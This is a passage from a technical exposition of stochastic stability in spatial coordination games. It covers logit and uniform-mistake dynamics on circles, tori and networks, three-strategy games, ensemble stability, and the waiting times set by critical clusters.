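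Real players make mistakes at some fixed rate, which experiments can estimate. Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos (2026) study, in *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality*, how often a finite network reaches perfect coordination, with every player using the risk-dominant strategy, when the noise does not vanish. Their stag hunt has a single parameter, the critical share, and includes the running example once the payoffs are rescaled.

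They prove that adding a link always raises the share of time the players spend in all-A. In the Gibbs formula, a new link multiplies the weight of each configuration by e^(3/T) if its two ends play A, by e^(2/T) if both play B, and by 1 if they differ, so all-A always gets the largest factor. For networks in which everyone has K neighbours, they also derive a noise level, proportional to K, that is low enough to guarantee a given degree of coordination. In the running example with 100 players, perfect coordination for 95 per cent of the time is guaranteed at T ≈ 0.26 with four neighbours and at T ≈ 0.53 with eight.

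These guarantees are very cautious. On the four-neighbour torus, nearly all departures from all-A are single mistakes, and each lowers the potential by 12. A population of 100 players is therefore in all-A 95 per cent of the time at T ≈ 1.6, about six times the guaranteed level. This estimate also doubles with eight neighbours, so the advice to add links still holds. But perfect coordination is a strict standard for a large population, because somebody is almost always making a mistake even when nearly everyone plays A.

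Wang and colleagues also ask how to distribute a fixed number of links, and conclude that everyone should have as nearly as possible the same number of neighbours. Their proof is sound for high noise. For large networks, they approximate the potential of a randomly chosen configuration by a bell curve, which describes typical configurations well, but at low noise the population is mostly in very untypical ones. The conclusion is still plausible at low noise, because players with few neighbours lose little by a mistake and so make many more mistakes, and the well-connected players cannot make up for this.

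### Everyone revising at once

As shown above, detailed balance requires players to revise one at a time, which they do in Blume's models. If everyone revises in the same period, the distribution changes.

When two players in the equal-risk game revise at once and neither makes a mistake, each adopts the other's last choice, so a matched pair stays matched and a mismatched pair stays mismatched. A single mistake changes a matched pair to a mismatched one or the reverse, and is equally likely in both cases. The players therefore mismatch half the time in the long run, at every noise level. If they revise one at a time instead, mismatches disappear as T falls to zero.

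For simultaneous revision on a lattice, there is again an explicit formula. The weight of a configuration is the product, over all players, of

e^(3k/T) + e^(2(4−k)/T),

where k is the number of A-neighbours the player has. As T falls to zero, only the larger term for each player counts. In the running example, a player surrounded by A contributes 12 to the exponent and a player surrounded by B contributes 8. All-A has the highest total, so A still wins when everybody revises at once.

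With equal risk on a torus with even sides, any player whose four neighbours agree contributes the same amount, whichever strategy those neighbours play. Every player's neighbours agree in all-A, all-B and the two chequerboard patterns, so the population spends a quarter of its time in each as the noise vanishes. The chequerboards get this share even though every player on them mismatches with every neighbour and earns nothing, and the potential is at its lowest possible value. If players sometimes miss a turn, the chequerboards disappear in the long run, because a single period in which only the B-players revise turns a chequerboard into all-A.

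Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2010), in *The logit-response dynamics*, give a general method for finding the stochastically stable configurations under the logit rule, regardless of which players revise at each step. They also show that the rule can fail to select the configuration with the highest potential in games where the potential reflects players' best responses but not the exact size of every payoff change.

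### Pairs that count unequally

A link must also matter equally to both of the players it connects. If one player in the running example counts the other's choice double, the loop of four moves sums to 5 or −5, depending on who moves first, instead of zero, and no potential exists. Unequal weights can also arise when payoffs are averages over neighbours instead of sums, because a player with two neighbours gives each a weight of 1/2 and a player with four gives each a weight of 1/4. On a torus everyone has the same number of neighbours, so the Gibbs formula still holds, but on a box with borders it no longer holds exactly.

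Blume and Durlauf's *Equilibrium Concepts for Social Interaction Models* finds that Gibbs-type equilibria typically do not exist unless the players are very much alike. But *Dynamics in near-potential games* (Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2013) shows that games close to a potential game inherit many of its properties, so slightly unequal weights do little harm.

*Priority Coordination Games* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) measures what is lost when the inequality is large. Vehicles at a junction without traffic lights each announce a priority level, and the higher level goes first. This is not a coordination game in the sense used here, since a tie has to be broken in favour of one vehicle. Suppose both drivers start low and driver 0 wins ties. Driver 1 gains by moving up, and driver 0 then gains by moving up too. Driver 1 and then driver 0 can go back down without losing anything. The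 payoff changes around this loop sum to 2.

Lin and colleagues split the players' incentives into a part that a potential can represent and a cyclic remainder. When a driver's payoff falls by the same amount for each vehicle that goes first, the remainder accounts for at least 1/(d + 1) of the total, measured by squared size, where d is the largest number of conflicts any vehicle has. For eight vehicles with four conflicts each, it is exactly one fifth. When the noise is high, the long-run distribution is still close to the Gibbs distribution of the potential part. But the population goes round some loops more often in one direction than the other, which cannot happen under detailed balance.

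All-A remains stochastically stable when players give their neighbours unequal weights. The comparison of mirrored configurations that Newton used for uniform mistakes does not need a potential. Whatever the weights, switching to A is at least as likely under the logit rule as the mirror-image switch to B, because coordinating on A is worth 3 per unit of weight and coordinating on B only 2. However, the formula for how much time the population spends in other configurations is lost.

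### Misreading the neighbours

Under the logit rule, players make errors in their choices, but they may also be wrong about what their neighbours are doing. Akyol and Vasconcelos (2026), in *Distributed Learning over Noisy Communication Networks*, study players who learn of their neighbours' choices through unreliable links, in a game that pays the same for matching on either strategy. A link may flip the message with probability p, or lose it with probability ε.

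If players receive many messages before each revision and respond to the average payoff, the Gibbs distribution still holds, and only the coupling changes. Message flips with probability p multiply it by 1 − 2p, and message losses with probability ε multiply it by 1 − ε. Unreliable links then have the same effect as a higher noise level.

In the running example, lost messages shrink both the coupling and the field, which is again equivalent to more noise. Flipped messages shrink the coupling but not the field. A player who cannot trust what he sees moves closer to assuming an even split, to which A is the better reply, so A's critical share falls from 0.4 to 0.375 when one message in ten is flipped, and to 1/3 when one in five is. Once 40 per cent are flipped, A is at least as good as B whatever the neighbours appear to be doing.

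If players instead act on a single message from each neighbour and take it at face value, detailed balance generally fails and there is no simple formula. Akyol and Vasconcelos show that behaviour still matches the averaged case when choice noise is high, and approaches it at any noise level as the number of messages per revision grows.

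## Three or more strategies, and why the number of players can matter

When players have only two strategies, A does better against an opponent equally likely to play either one, it is a best response for any player with at least half of his neighbours playing A, and all-A has the highest potential. With a third strategy, these advantages can belong to different strategies, and in some games no strategy has them. The long-run outcome then depends more heavily on the lattice and on the kind of mistakes players make. In one game it also depends on whether there are 11 or 13 players.

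### Pairwise comparisons, half-dominance and potential

The simplest way to extend risk dominance to three or more strategies is to compare them two at a time and look for one that risk-dominates each of the others. Morris, Rob and Shin proposed a stricter test. A strategy is half-dominant if it is the only best response whenever at least half of the opponents play it, whatever the rest play. A half-dominant strategy risk-dominates every other strategy, because the definition covers the case where opponents split evenly between it and one other strategy.

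Some games with three strategies also have a potential. Two players who mismatch then contribute the same amount whichever of them one looks at, so this amount cancels when one compares their strategies, and the strategy with the higher potential when both play it is risk-dominant. The strategy with the highest potential therefore wins every pairwise comparison. It need not be half-dominant, as these payoffs show:

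| | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Play A** | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| **Play B** | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| **Play C** | 0 | 3 | 4 |

No pair contributes more than 5 to the potential, so when noise is low, a population following the logit rule on any lattice spends nearly all its time with everyone playing A. But against an opponent equally likely to play A or C, A earns 2.5 and B earns 3.

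Weidenholzer collects results showing that, with uniform mistakes, a half-dominant strategy is the only long-run outcome in a large well-mixed population. The same is true on the circle and the four-neighbour torus, under the same conditions on their size as for the risk-dominant strategy in two-strategy games. The proofs for two strategies carry over because they use only the fact that a player prefers A when half of his neighbours play it.

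### Young's game

Young devised a game in which one strategy wins every pairwise comparison without being half-dominant:

| | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Play A** | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| **Play B** | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| **Play C** | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Against an even split of A and B, A earns 6.5 and B earns 6. Against an even split of A and C, A earns 4 and C earns 3. A therefore risk-dominates both B and C, but B is the best response to the even split of A and C, where it earns 5. B does tolerably well against every strategy, while A earns nothing against C.

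Suppose that 101 players all interact with one another and make uniform mistakes. Leaving all-A takes the fewest mistakes when players switch to C. An A-player facing a share c of C-players earns 8(1 − c) on average and would earn 5 by playing B, so B becomes the best response once c exceeds 3/8, which takes 38 mistakes. The remaining A-players then move to B, and the C-players follow. Leaving all-B takes 40 mistakes, a share of 2/5 switching to A, and any mistaken switches to C only make B more attractive. From all-C, 13 mistakes are enough to reach all-B. Since B's radius of 40 exceeds its coradius of 38, all-B is the long-run outcome.

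On a circle with one neighbour on each side, A wins. A single A-player in an all-B population converts both neighbours, because they earn 13 by playing A and 12 by playing B. A can even spread from a single player in an all-C population. That player's neighbours first switch to B, which earns them 10, compared with 8 for A. Once the players beyond them have also switched to B, the neighbours do best by switching to A.

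The population can leave all-A only if every stretch of four adjacent players includes at least one mistake, which means at least 26 mistakes on a circle of 101. If four adjacent A-players make no mistakes, then as long as the middle two play A, each of the outer two has an A-neighbour and chooses A or B, never C. Each of the middle two then has one neighbour playing A and the other playing A or B, so A remains best for both. A later spreads back from this pair.

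A mistaken C-player in the well-mixed population lowers the value of A for everyone, and 38 such players are enough to make everyone abandon A. On the circle, a mistaken C-player affects only its two neighbours, who switch to B for a while before A returns from both sides. Weidenholzer reports that he and Alós-Ferrer generalised this to any three-strategy game on the two-neighbour circle, where a strategy that wins all its pairwise comparisons is the long-run outcome. This no longer holds with more strategies. The two also found a game whose long-run outcome on the circle is a mixture of strategies.

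### A strategy that nobody should play

Kim and Wong showed that a third strategy can change the outcome even if it is worse than the other two whatever the opponent does. Such a strategy is strictly dominated, and no rational player would use it. Weidenholzer illustrates their objection by adding a strategy C to the running example. With his penalty parameter W set to 5, the payoffs are:

| | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
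|---|---|---|---|
| **Play A** | 3 | 2 | −10 |
| **Play B** | 0 | 4 | −5 |
| **Play C** | −15 | −15 | −15 |

Meeting a C-player hurts an A-player more than a B-player. In a well-mixed population of 101 where everyone plays A, if 38 players switch to C by mistake, the others prefer B. It still takes 40 mistakes to leave all-B, so B is now the long-run outcome. These are the same numbers as in Young's game.

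With a larger penalty, such as W = 300, A earns −600 against C and B earns −300, so a single C-player is enough to make the other hundred prefer B. Kim and Wong prove that adding one strategy, dominated by all the others, can make any Nash equilibrium of the original game the long-run outcome in this way.

This does not happen on a large circle. If W is greater than 3, one C-player between two A-players makes both of them switch to B, because they earn −W by playing B and 3 − 2W by playing A. The C-player then moves to B too. However large the penalty, this creates only three B-players in a row, and these switch back to A, starting at both ends, since a player with one neighbour of each kind earns 5 by playing A and 4 by playing B. Weidenholzer notes that five players are enough for A to survive one such mistake. The argument about stretches of four players also applies here, so leaving all-A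 takes at least 26 mistakes on a circle of 101, and reaching it from all-B takes one.

The objection also assumes that all mistakes are equally likely. With W = 5, a player in an all-A population loses 18 per encounter by switching to C and 3 by switching to B. Each C-player lowers A's lead over B by 8 and each B-player by 5, so a switch to C reduces the lead by less than twice as much as a switch to B but loses the player six times as much. Under the logit rule, players leave all-A by switching directly to B, and in a large population A is again the long-run outcome.

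### Paying to use both conventions

People who deal with two groups can sometimes learn both conventions. Oyama and Takahashi (2010), in *Contagion and Uninvadability in Social Networks with Bilingual Option*, study this choice in an infinite population that follows the best-response rule without mistakes. A bilingual player pays a cost e per encounter, uses A with A-players, and uses B with everybody else. In the running example the payoffs become:

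| | Other plays A | Other is bilingual | Other plays B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Play A** | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| **Bilingual** | 3 − e | 4 − e | 4 − e |
| **Play B** | 0 | 4 | 4 |

With only two strategies, B cannot spread from a finite group on any lattice, because its critical share is 3/5. Suppose that e is below 1/2, and that on a line with one neighbour on each side, a few adjacent players start with B and everyone else with A. The A-player next to the group has one neighbour of each kind. He would earn an average of 2 from B, 2.5 from A and 3.5 − e from being bilingual, so he becomes bilingual. The next A-player now has one bilingual neighbour and one A-neighbour. He would earn 3 from A and 3.5 − e from being bilingual, so he becomes bilingual too. The first player then has no A-neighbour, so he drops A and saves e. These steps repeat, and B spreads along the line behind a strip of bilingual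 players.

To spread at costs between 1/2 and 3/4, B needs a lattice with more neighbours per player. If e is 0.6, it spreads along a line where each player gives a weight of 0.35 to each nearest neighbour and 0.15 to each player two steps away. Oyama and Takahashi show that the exact limit is the extra payoff of common B over common A, times the loss from deserting common A, divided by twice the difference between what A and B earn in a mismatch. Here the limit is (1 × 3)/(2 × 2) = 3/4. Below 3/4, B can spread from a finite group on some network, and A cannot displace it on any network. Above 3/4, the roles are reversed.

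In other games there is a range of costs in which either strategy can spread, each on a suitable network. For example, if two players each get 11 when both choose B and 10 when both choose A, and the A-player gets 3 and the B-player 0 when they choose differently, the range is 5/3 to 40/19, or about 1.67 to 2.11.

Payoff levels matter here, unlike with two strategies. Adding 1 to both payoffs against a B-player in the running example leaves A's critical share at 2/5 but raises the limit on e from 3/4 to 1. The larger the gain from moving everyone to B, the larger the e a player at the boundary will accept to deal with both sides.

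### Games in which comparisons run in a circle

In rock-paper-scissors, each strategy beats one of the others and loses to the remaining one. Miękisz notes that with payoffs of 2 for a win, 1 for a tie and 0 for a loss, this game has no Nash configuration on the line or on the four-neighbour grid.

In rock-paper-scissors with two or four neighbours, no configuration is a Nash equilibrium, so under the best-response rule some player always wants to switch. A player's balance is his wins minus his losses against his neighbours. If r, s and p neighbours play rock, scissors and paper, the balance is s − p for rock, p − r for scissors and r − s for paper. These three numbers add up to zero, so the largest is positive unless r, s and p are all equal, which is impossible with two or four neighbours. In a Nash configuration, every player would therefore have a positive balance. But every win is a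 neighbour's loss, so the balances of a finite population must add up to zero. On an infinite grid, wins and losses between players inside a large square cancel, and there are too few games across its border to give every player in the square a positive balance.

On a triangular lattice, each player has six neighbours, and Nash configurations exist. In one, rows of rock, scissors and paper repeat in that order, so every player has two neighbours of each kind and earns 6 from any choice.

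A coordination game can also have a cycle in its pairwise comparisons. Miękisz, in *Statistical Mechanics of Spatial Evolutionary Games*, gives this example:

| | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Play A** | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| **Play B** | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Play C** | 0 | 0 | 3 |

B risk-dominates A, C risk-dominates B, and A risk-dominates C. On a circle where each player has two neighbours, a single mistake is enough for B to take over from A, C from B, and A from C. With uniform mistakes, all three conventions are therefore stochastically stable.

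The logit rule separates the three conventions because the mistakes that start the moves between them lose different amounts. When the noise T is low, a mistake that loses L has a probability of about e^(−L/T), so the resistance of a transition is the total payoff that players lose along the way. The mistake that starts the move from A to B loses 2, the one from C to A loses 2, and the one from B to C loses 4. The lowest-resistance tree rooted at all-B uses the first two moves and has a resistance of 4. The trees rooted at all-A and all-C have a resistance of 6, so all-B is the long-run outcome, even though it gives players the lowest payoff of the three conventions.

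### A circle where the winner depends on its size

In these examples of the logit rule, the number of players has no effect on which convention wins. In *Stochastic stability in spatial games*, Miękisz constructs a game in which it does. Players again have one neighbour on each side:

| | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Play A** | 1 + α | 0 | 1.5 |
| **Play B** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
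| **Play C** | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Here α lies between 0 and 0.5. C gives the highest payoff and is also half-dominant. Against an even split of A and C, C earns 1.5 and A earns less, 1.25 + α/2.

With uniform mistakes, C is selected, as half-dominance implies. One mistake is enough to take the population from all-A or all-B to all-C. Leaving all-C takes mistakes by about half the players, because two adjacent C-players always keep each other playing C. Miękisz's lecture notes give a total of about n/2 + 1 mistakes for the best tree rooted at all-B and 2 for the best tree rooted at all-C.

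Under the logit rule, the mistakes by which A replaces C can be very cheap. A C-player with one A-neighbour and one C-neighbour earns 3, and would earn 2.5 + α by switching to A. He loses only 0.5 − α. With α = 0.4 the losses are:

| Transition | First mistake | Each further player | Total with n players |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 2.8 | 0 | 2.8 |
| A to C | 2.8 | 0 | 2.8 |
| B to C | 4 | 0 | 4 |
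| C to A | 3 | 0.1, except the last | 3 + 0.1(n − 2) |

The lowest-resistance tree rooted at all-C has a resistance of 2.8 + 4 = 6.8, whatever the size of the circle. The lowest-resistance tree rooted at all-B goes from C to A and then from A to B, with a resistance of 5.8 + 0.1(n − 2). This is 6.7 with 11 players, so all-B is the long-run outcome, but 6.9 with 13 players, so all-C is the long-run outcome. The two trees have equal resistance with 12 players. The direct route from C to B has a much higher resistance, since the first mistake loses 6 and each further player to switch loses 1.

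For other values of α, the change comes at 2 + 1/(0.5 − α) players, which is 6 for α = 0.25 and 102 for α = 0.49. Strategy A affects the outcome even though the population spends almost no time at all-A, because it gives the players a low-loss route from C to B. Each additional player on the circle lengthens the route and adds a small loss.

So half-dominance does not guarantee stochastic stability under the logit rule. Miękisz reports a sufficient condition from Blume: all-A is stochastically stable if the smallest loss from switching away from all-A is greater than the largest loss from leaving any other convention for A. With two strategies, this is the same as risk dominance (3 > 2 in the running example). In the circle game, C fails the test because the smallest loss from leaving all-C is 1.5, while a player who leaves all-B for C loses 2.

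Blume's condition also implies half-dominance. Suppose half of a player's opponents play A. Against them, A leads every other strategy by at least the first number. Against any other opponent, the best reply is to play the same strategy, so no strategy beats A by more than the second number. A is therefore ahead overall. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since C fails it with 13 players too and still wins.

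### Ensemble stability

All these predictions fix the number of players and then let the noise go to zero. In a large population at ordinary noise levels, the exact configuration they predict almost never occurs. In the running example with T = 2 on a 100 × 100 torus, about 25 players are making a mistake at any time, and the chance that all 10,000 are playing A is about 1 in 10¹¹, even though more than 99 per cent of them do play A.

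Miękisz therefore defines a second kind of stability. A configuration is ensemble stable at a given noise level if, in every sufficiently large population, each player departs from it with a small probability. It is low-noise ensemble stable if lowering the noise enough makes this probability as small as we like. Here the population becomes large before the noise falls, whereas for stochastic stability the noise falls to zero in a population of fixed size.

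His example of how the two differ is a game on the four-neighbour torus under the logit rule:

| | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Play A** | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| **Play B** | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Play C** | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Both players in a pair always earn the same payoff, so the payoffs are also the potential. All-B and all-C tie for its highest value. As the noise vanishes, a population of any fixed size spends half its time at each. But Miękisz proves that only all-C is low-noise ensemble stable, so when the noise is low and the population is large enough, almost everyone plays C.

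The reason is that C-players have more ways to make a small mistake. A player in all-C loses 4 by switching to either A or B, while a player in all-B loses 4 by switching to C but 8 by switching to A. There are therefore about twice as many configurations with one small mistake near all-C as near all-B. Each player contributes a factor of about 1 + 2e^(−4/T) to the total weight of the configurations near all-C, and about 1 + e^(−4/T) to the weight of those near all-B. These factors multiply across players, so with N players the population spends about e^(N·e^(−4/T)) times as long near all-C as near all-B.

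At T = 0.5 this ratio is 1.03 on a 10 × 10 torus and almost 30 on a 100 × 100 torus. The number of players needed for C to gain a clear lead grows very quickly as the noise falls:

| Noise level T | Players at which C leads by nearly 3 to 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3,000 |
| 0.4 | 22,000 |
| 0.3 | 620,000 |
| 0.25 | 8.9 million |

The calculation ignores configurations in which large regions of B and C coexist. To rule them out, Miękisz adapts a proof by Jean Bricmont and Joseph Slawny for a closely related model of particles. He covers the grid with overlapping squares of e^(5/T) players each. A square near all-C contains on average about e^(1/T) more low-loss mistakes than a square near all-B, which makes near-all-B squares extremely unlikely. More serious disturbances, such as a border between the two strategies, lose at least 6 and occur only about e^(−1/T) times per square. So when the noise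 is low, almost every square is close to all-C.

A large population can also play C when C has slightly lower potential than B. Suppose two players who both choose B each get 2 + δ instead of 2. All-B now has the highest potential and is the only stochastically stable configuration, and B is also payoff-dominant and half-dominant. But B's lead in potential is only 2δ per player, while the extra mistakes that lose little payoff give C an advantage of about T·e^(−4/T) per player. A large population therefore plays C at noise levels where T·e^(−4/T) is greater than 2δ. With δ = 0.00001, a large enough population plays C at T = 0.5 and B at T = 0.35, with an abrupt change at about T = 0.4.

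A strategy can change which equilibrium is selected without being an equilibrium itself. Miękisz changes A's payoffs to 0 against A, 0.1 against B and 1 against C, and sets B's payoff against A to 0.1. C is now better than A against every opponent. If nobody could play A, the population would settle on B at every noise level. With A available, a large population can again settle on C at intermediate noise, even though only about one player in 3,000 is playing A at any time at T = 0.5. This differs from Kim and Wong's game, where the dominated strategy makes it easy to leave a convention for good. Here it only gives C-players another mistake that lowers their payoff only slightly, and they soon correct it.

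The same thing can happen with two strategies if people interact in threes. Miękisz's *Stochastic stability in spatial three-player games* places players on a triangular lattice, where each takes part in the six triangles around him. Suppose three A-players earn 2 each, three B-players earn 3 each, a B-player who meets one player of each kind loses 1, and everyone else gets 0. All-A and all-B then have the same potential. A player who switches by mistake loses 12 at all-A and 18 at all-B, so mistakes are more common around all-A, and in a large population A wins even though players earn more at all-B. In a two-player game with two strategies, equal potential makes these two losses equal, so neither convention has this advantage.

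### When zero-noise predictions hold

A zero-noise prediction literally describes a population in which, most of the time, nobody is making a mistake. This requires the number of players multiplied by the probability of the mistake that loses the least payoff to be well below 1. In the tied grid game at T = 0.5, that means far fewer than 3,000 players. Miękisz doubts that large populations would meet this requirement. He cites van Damme and Weibull's argument that avoiding mistakes takes effort, which suggests that people will settle for a low mistake rate rather than one that approaches zero.

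A population that fails this test may still end up at the predicted convention, because smaller losses from mistakes decide the outcome only when two conventions have nearly equal potential. In the running example, a mistake loses 8 at all-B and 12 at all-A. At T = 1 this difference favors B by about 0.0003 per player, while A's lead in potential is 2 per player. The zero-noise and large-population predictions are both A.

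This comparison is harder in games without a potential, because researchers have no formula for the long-run distribution. In the circle game with α = 0.5, for example, a C-player with one A-neighbour loses nothing by switching to A. The total payoff loss along the route from C to B therefore does not grow with the circle, and Miękisz proves that all-B is stochastically stable for any number of players. He nevertheless conjectures that at any low but fixed noise level, a large enough population mostly plays C, because the smallest loss from a mistake is 3 at all-C and 4 at all-B. His computer simulations agree with the conjecture.

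## How long selection takes

Even if a population is certain to reach all-A eventually, the wait may be far longer than the population lasts. Ellison's (2000) test for selection, the modified coradius, also limits this wait, because the share of the long run a population spends at a convention depends on how fast it moves towards that convention and away from it. If the modified coradius is m, the expected wait under uniform mistakes grows no faster than ε^(−m) as ε shrinks.

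### Waiting for mistakes

If everyone starts with B in the running example, the time needed to leave B depends on how many mistakes must occur close together before best response alone can complete the switch.

| Population | Mistakes needed | Wait grows like |
|---|---|---|
| N players, everyone with everyone | about 2(N − 1)/5 | ε^(−2(N−1)/5) |
| Circle, k neighbours on each side | at most k | at most ε^(−k) |
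| Torus, four neighbours | 2 | ε^(−2) |

With 101 players who all interact with one another, the exponent is 40, so at ε = 1/100 the formula gives 10⁸⁰. This is an overestimate, because the formula ignores how many different sets of 40 players could err. Suppose one randomly chosen player revises at a time, and let a round be the time in which each player revises once on average. The expected wait until 40 players are playing A is then about 10⁵⁰ rounds at ε = 1/100 and about 10¹³ rounds at ε = 1/10. With 11 players, only four must play A at once, and at ε = 1/10 that takes about 25 rounds.

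On a circle where each player has one neighbour on each side, a single mistake can start A spreading. With 101 players and ε = 1/100, about one player errs each round, and two times out of three a neighbour switches to A before the player who erred switches back. The run of A players then grows by about one player at each end per round. After 25 rounds, about 98 per cent of the players have switched to A. A circle of a million players takes no longer, because it has proportionally more places where a run can start. This difference in waiting times is why Ellison found history decisive in large well-mixed populations but not among players with a few fixed neighbours.

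On the four-neighbour torus, two mistakes can create a 2 × 2 block of A-players, which needs further mistakes to grow. A mistake can also destroy the block. If one of its four players errs, two others are left with one A-neighbour each, and with probability 2/3 one of them switches to B before the first switches back, after which the block disappears. If one of the eight B-players along its sides errs, the player next to him along that side has two A-neighbours, and with probability 1/2 switches to A before the first switches back. His switch completes a 2 × 3 rectangle. Mistakes at the four diagonal positions can also enlarge the block. Growth is more than twice as likely as collapse, so under uniform mistakes the critical cluster has only four players.

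### The critical cluster under the logit rule

The logit rule makes growth harder, because a B-player who starts a new row loses 3, while an A-player who leaves the corner of a rectangle loses only 2. Under uniform mistakes, the two errors are equally likely.

The potential makes the comparison exact. Take n A-players surrounded by B, and let P be the number of links between the two groups. Common A adds 3 to the potential, common B adds 2 and a mismatch adds nothing, so the cluster lowers the potential below its level at all-B by

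2.5P − 2n.

The cheapest way to grow keeps the cluster as compact as possible:

| A-players | Shape | Boundary links P | Potential lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | single player | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | pair | 6 | 11 |
| 3 | corner or row | 8 | 14 |
| 4 | 2 × 2 | 8 | 12 |
| 5 | 2 × 2 plus one | 10 | 15 |
| 6 | 2 × 3 | 10 | 13 |
| 7 | 2 × 3 plus one | 12 | 16 |
| 8 | 2 × 3 plus two | 12 | 14 |
| 9 | 3 × 3 | 12 | 12 |
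| 12 | 3 × 4 | 14 | 11 |
| 16 | 4 × 4 | 16 | 8 |
| 25 | 5 × 5 | 20 | 0 |

The loss in potential peaks at 16, with seven players. The first player in each new row lowers the potential by 3 and each player who joins the row raises it by 2, so a row of two leaves the potential 1 lower than before and a row of three leaves it 1 higher. Later rows begin from a smaller loss, so the total loss never reaches 16 again.

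To undo a row of three, two players must leave at a loss of 2 each before the third gains by leaving. The barrier is therefore 4, more than the 3 needed to start another row, so a rectangle at least three players wide tends to grow. A row of two has a barrier of only 2, so narrower rectangles tend to shrink. The seventh player must also stand against one of the long sides of the 2 × 3 rectangle. On a short side he would start a 2 × 4 rectangle, and the path out of that rectangle reaches a peak of 17.

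E. J. Neves and Roberto Schonmann proved the general result for the Ising model in 1991, in *Critical Droplets and Metastability for a Glauber Dynamics at Very Low Temperatures*. On a grid of fixed size, as the noise vanishes, rectangles whose shorter side is below a critical length almost certainly shrink, and the others almost certainly grow. The critical length is the loss from the two extra boundary links that a new row creates, divided by the gain per player and rounded up. Here it is 5/2, rounded up to 3.

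The wait on a fixed grid therefore grows like e^(16/T). The factor in front follows from counting the ways over the peak. A 2 × 3 rectangle can lie in two directions and has two long sides. A seventh player in the middle of a long side has two neighbours who may join him before he leaves, so he succeeds with probability 2/3, and one at either end succeeds with probability 1/2. This adds up to 20/3 for each position on the grid. At low noise, the expected wait on a torus of N players is then about

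3e^(16/T) / (20N) rounds.

On a 10 × 10 torus at T = 1, this is roughly 13,000 rounds, or more than a thousand years if people reconsider once a month. The same population would eventually spend e^200 times as long at all-A as at all-B, but that ratio can't be used to estimate how long the first move takes.

### Many clusters at once

Because of the factor 1/N, the first critical cluster forms sooner on a larger grid. At T = 1, the wait is about 130 rounds on a 100 × 100 torus. When the wait is this short, the time the cluster needs to spread also matters, and other clusters form while it is spreading.

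A long, flat side of a cluster advances when a player starts a new row, which happens at a rate of about e^(−3/T) per player per round. The new row then spreads sideways at about one player per round, so in t rounds it can cover about t players. Along a stretch of that length, about t²·e^(−3/T) new starts appear in t rounds. The row is complete once this number is about 1, so each row takes about e^(1.5/T) rounds.

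The same reasoning works for the whole grid. In t rounds a cluster grows to an area of about t²·e^(−3/T), while new clusters appear at a rate of e^(−16/T) per player and round. They cover the grid when t³·e^(−19/T) is about 1, and so

t ≈ e^(19/(3T)), or about e^(6.3/T).

This holds once each side of the grid is longer than about e^(4.8/T) players. At T = 0.5, the sides are about 16,000 players long and the wait is of the order of 300,000 rounds. The exponential for a fixed grid is e^32, or about 80 trillion. Beyond that side length, the wait no longer depends on the population size. Under uniform mistakes, a similar argument gives a wait of roughly 1/ε on a very large torus, instead of order 1/ε², apart from slowly varying factors.

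### Which networks are fast

*Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models* (Montanari and Saberi, 2008) extends the calculation to any network. The players switch from B to A one at a time in some order. The value at each point is the number of links between A-players and B-players, minus a fixed amount for each A-player that represents A's advantage. The highest value is the peak for that order, and the lowest peak of any order is the network's tilted cutwidth.

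In the running example on the four-neighbour grid, each A-player counts for 0.8 links. With seven A-players the value is 12 − 7 × 0.8 = 6.4, and multiplying by the coupling of 1.25 and by 2 gives the 16 found above.

Montanari and Saberi prove that under the logit rule, as the noise vanishes, the logarithm of the wait is proportional to the tilted cutwidth. They measure the wait from the worst starting configuration, in which part of the network may already play A, so the relevant value is the largest tilted cutwidth among all groups of B-players that could remain. The hardest step of the proof shows that the easiest route never requires an A-player to go back to B, so it is enough to compare the orders in which players switch.

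The number of neighbours alone does not determine the peak. The last column of the next table uses rescaled payoffs, which give every player the same total stake as a player with four neighbours.

| Population | Players at the peak | Potential lost | Potential lost, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, one neighbour on each side | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Circle, two neighbours on each side | 2 | 11 | 11 |
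| Torus, four neighbours | 7 | 16 | 16 |
| 101 players, everyone with everyone | 40 | 4,100 | 164 |

The first three values do not depend on the number of players, as long as the circle or torus is not tiny. The rescaled value for the fully mixed population grows in proportion to the population's size.

Montanari and Saberi find the same division among large networks in general:

- If players have positions in a space with a fixed number of dimensions, have links only within a fixed distance, and do not crowd together, the peak stays bounded as the population grows. On a grid with any fixed number of dimensions, they show that this also holds for uniform mistakes and for simultaneous revision.
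- If everyone has the same number of neighbours k, drawn at random, the peak grows in proportion to the population, provided that A's advantage is not too large. In the running example their condition is 0.2k < k − 2, which holds for any k of three or more.
- If players on a grid also have long-range links, the result depends on how quickly the chance of a link falls with distance. When it falls slowly, the network behaves like a random one. When it falls quickly, A spreads as on a grid until small, tightly knit groups of B-players hold it up at the very end. The wait then still increases with the population, but the known lower bound on the peak grows more slowly than the logarithm of the population's size.

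Selection times differ greatly between a grid and a random network, even when each player has four neighbours in both. A cluster on a grid can grow large while most of its links stay inside it. In a random network, nearly every sizeable group has many links to outsiders, and A's advantage cannot make up for them until the group includes a substantial part of the population.

By contrast, random links and people with very many contacts speed up an infection, because it needs only one contact to spread. In *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games*, Montanari and Saberi (2009) use this difference to question whether technologies and political beliefs spread the way viruses do. Their argument applies when a person wants to match several neighbours. A habit that people adopt after hearing of it from one friend would still spread like an infection.

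### Fast selection at moderate noise

For any fixed network, all these waits grow without bound as the noise goes to zero. Even on the grid, where the peak doesn't depend on the population, e^(16/T) is enormous when T is small. But if T is too large, players choose almost at random and no convention lasts. In *The Dynamics of Social Innovation*, Young therefore asks which noise levels let a population reach a new convention soon and stay with it.

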